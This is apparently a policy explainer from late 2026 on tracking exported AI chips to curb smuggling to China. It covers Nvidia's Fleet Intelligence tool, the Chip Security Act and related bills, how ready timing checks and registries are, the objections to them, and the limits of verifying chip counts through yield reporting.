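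A late response to a timing check proves little, because the chip may be on a slow connection. A chip that never responds may have gone to China, or its owner may have unplugged it for repairs. Either result only gives BIS a reason to investigate, and BIS needs a registry to know whom to ask. CSET therefore recommends backing timing checks with physical inspections. It also wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even as it changes hands, which amounts to a registry.

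### What Nvidia has built

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025. Data-centre operators install the tool to monitor their GPUs' power use, temperature and location, and it was optional at first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. It also uses cryptography to check that a GPU has not been tampered with (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

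On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool. Operators can use it to show BIS auditors the identity and location of their chips. Nvidia said it covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

That is about 1% of one year's data-centre chips by the estimate above, and less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. The 100,000 chips are also the wrong sample for catching smugglers, because their owners joined voluntarily. Making the tool compulsory should help, but Nvidia has not announced a start date, a list of chip models or any penalty for refusing.

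Voltgrid News adds that Fleet Intelligence relies on attestation, in which a GPU signs a report about itself, and that Nvidia supports this only on Blackwell, the B200's generation, and its successor. IAPS researchers had argued that the H100 could also support attestation, since it has the necessary keys. If it can't, or if Nvidia never writes the software, Fleet Intelligence couldn't verify most of the chips smuggled in 2024, even if they came back online.

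### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a layperson who read the bill closely, quotes the main clause. Under that clause, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that goes abroad. The definition is broad enough that Commerce could choose timed signals, or periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site.

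Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections could still be announced in advance. An owner who knows the date can prepare, which is why nuclear inspections often come at short notice. Signed answers from registered chips would stop an owner from passing off borrowed chips as the missing ones, but only a surprise inspection would stop the owner from bringing the missing chips back for the day.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, opposed the tracking requirements in March as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, gave a different account of Nvidia's view. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster recalled the company's representatives reacting with "yeah, of course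 we can do this". Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing, but the Fleet Intelligence announcement three weeks later fits Foster's account better than the trade association's.

The bill's sponsors want to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the Act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the addition on 3 December. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), he was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. Negotiators expected to release the combined text within days, but it was not law as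 of 5 December.

Scott accepted two other bills at the same time. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment. Of the three, only the Chip Security Act deals with where a chip goes after a lawful sale.

### How ready the technology is

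Ansari rates each mechanism by how much development it still needs. "Near-term" means that it takes engineering but no basic research.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Deployable now |
| Searching customs data for unusual trade routes | Deployable now |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Timing checks in software | Near-term |
| Timing checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Needs research and development |
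| Disabling chips remotely | Needs research and development; politically speculative |

Scher and Thiergart reach much the same order. Inspections could start immediately if countries let inspectors in. Checks built into chips would avoid these visits, but they need better protection for the private key. Ansari cites the IAPS researchers' figure of under $1 million over several years for several dozen landmark servers. CSET calls the cost of a full system "feasible but non-trivial", which is plausible because paying people to follow up leads costs more than the servers.

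The danger from weakly protected keys depends on who is attacking. Ansari says a state with a good semiconductor laboratory could extract a key from a chip it holds, but considers it implausible to do so for thousands of chips one by one. That makes key extraction less of a concern for smuggling on the scale of 2024 and 2025. Tampering with the design or the factory is a more serious danger because it could affect every chip in a production run. The registry is a lesser risk because it stores only public keys, which a thief could not use to forge an answer.

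### Objections and replies

Nvidia's best-known objection, which it made in August 2025, is that secret backdoors and "kill switches", which let someone disable a chip remotely, would give hackers a way in. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) points out that the bill before Congress would not mandate kill switches. A timing check needs only a chip that can sign a number, which the newest GPUs already do. Still, any software that answers outside messages can contain bugs, and Ansari cites repeated breaches of Intel's protected-computing feature as a warning.

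Other critics worry about who sees the data. A list of a company's chips and their movements would reveal a good deal about its plans, and Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through computing power, warned that oppressive officials could misuse a registry. CSET proposes having a certified third party run the servers. Timing checks also reveal only a chip's approximate location. But the best protection for private individuals is a definition that keeps their computers out of the registry, and that definition becomes harder to write as ordinary computers improve.

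The effect on sales is uncertain. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a server company that sells in Malaysia, told Martin that new rules were already another hurdle for honest customers, but that the company would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. Buyers abroad might also turn to Chinese chips that don't report to the US government. Buyers in China are doing so anyway. Tang and Tran (2026) find in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that even the decision to sell H200s there does not appear to have changed China's drive to make its own chips.

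A harder problem, raised in Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A GPU in Singapore may serve an American company or a customer with ties to China. In the case Morales reported, ByteDance used B200s through the operator Nscale, and a location check would have shown only that the chips were in Norway. BIS therefore has to rely on operators to investigate their customers.

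Chips sold before a registry opens become less of a problem over time. If the total TPP of new chips doubles every year, each year's chips have as much TPP as all earlier chips combined. Two years after opening, a registry would cover about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, assuming every maker took part and no old chips had been scrapped. After four years, it would cover about 94%. Slower growth would delay this, and a government that wanted to hide a training run would have good reason to keep its old chips.

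Time alone would not bring chips from non-participating makers into a registry. Huawei's Ascend chips would not appear in an American registry, and landmark servers would not report them missing. Only a treaty that China joined could cover them, and its inspectors would have to compare the number of registered chips with the number the factories could have made.

A plant could get around that comparison by understating its yield. A standard silicon wafer holds roughly 60 dies the size of an H100's, so a plant that processes 10,000 wafers makes about 600,000 dies. If half of them work but the plant reports only 40%, 60,000 working chips go unregistered. To rule that out, inspectors would also have to count the rejected dies, inside plants that guard their yield figures closely.
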